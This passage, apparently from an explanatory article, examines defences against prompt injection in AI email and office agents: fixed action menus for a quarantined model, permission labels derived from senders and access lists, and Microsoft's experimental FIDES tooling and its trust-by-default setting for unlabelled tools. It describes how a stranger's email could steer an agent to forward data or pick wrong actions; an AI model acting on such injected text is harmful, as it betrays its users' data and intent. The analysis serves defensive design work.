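Costa and colleagues also sorted AgentDojo's tasks by whether the right tool calls depend on the data. Only 5% of tasks in the office environment have this dependence, compared with about 43% in banking and Slack. That helps explain why FIDES kept more of its usefulness in the office tests. A real inbox is surely less predictable, since each message may require a different action.

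A fixed list of actions is a partial solution. For each email, the quarantined model could choose among "schedule a meeting", "send an out-of-office reply" and "forward", and the planning model would act on the choice without reading the email. An attacker could make the quarantined model choose the wrong action but couldn't add a new one. The developer should therefore include only actions that would be tolerable if a stranger chose them. That rules out forwarding to an address the email supplies, but most offices could allow a standard out-of-office reply.

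A menu won't cover everything people write to each other about. An assistant could leave the remaining messages for the user, which would make it less impressive than a fully autonomous one but still useful if most mail were routine. The benchmarks don't measure how much of a real person's inbox the menu would cover, which matters more to a buyer than AgentDojo's percentages.

### Who would write the rules

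Critics can reasonably object that users won't maintain any of this. Most of the rules Yan's participants set only postponed the decision. Someone who won't decide in advance whether an assistant may send email is unlikely to keep a list of who may read each folder.

However, much of the information already exists. Emails have senders and recipients, shared files have access lists, and banks keep lists of payees. Software can turn these into labels without asking the user. The labels are imperfect because companies often share files too widely, but an agent that respects them at least won't send a file to someone who couldn't already open it. The objection is therefore stronger for a private user with one mailbox and no administrator than for a company that already manages access to its files.

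Most of the remaining work falls on developers. To connect a new MCP server to Microsoft's experimental labelling software, a developer has to describe each tool's output, write a function that passes labels through the tool, and write or choose a policy. For ROPE, a language model drafted the table of sensitive arguments and the researchers reviewed it, which suggests this part may not take long. Someone still has to update the table whenever a tool changes.

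Microsoft has done the most to put these ideas into products. In May 2026, it announced in *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* that FIDES was available in its Agent Framework, a toolkit for developers. GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding agent that runs in a terminal, also has a version of FIDES, but it doesn't yet cover all tools. Both versions are experimental and off by default.

The Agent Framework's default is also worrying, because it treats whatever an unlabelled tool returns as trusted and public. If a developer forgot to label a mail connector, the software would treat a stranger's email as the company's own text. Microsoft has asked developers whether unlabelled data should count as untrusted instead. That would block more legitimate calls at first, but developers would notice the blocked calls and fix the labels. Under the current default, nobody is likely to notice a missing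 label because the calls still go through.
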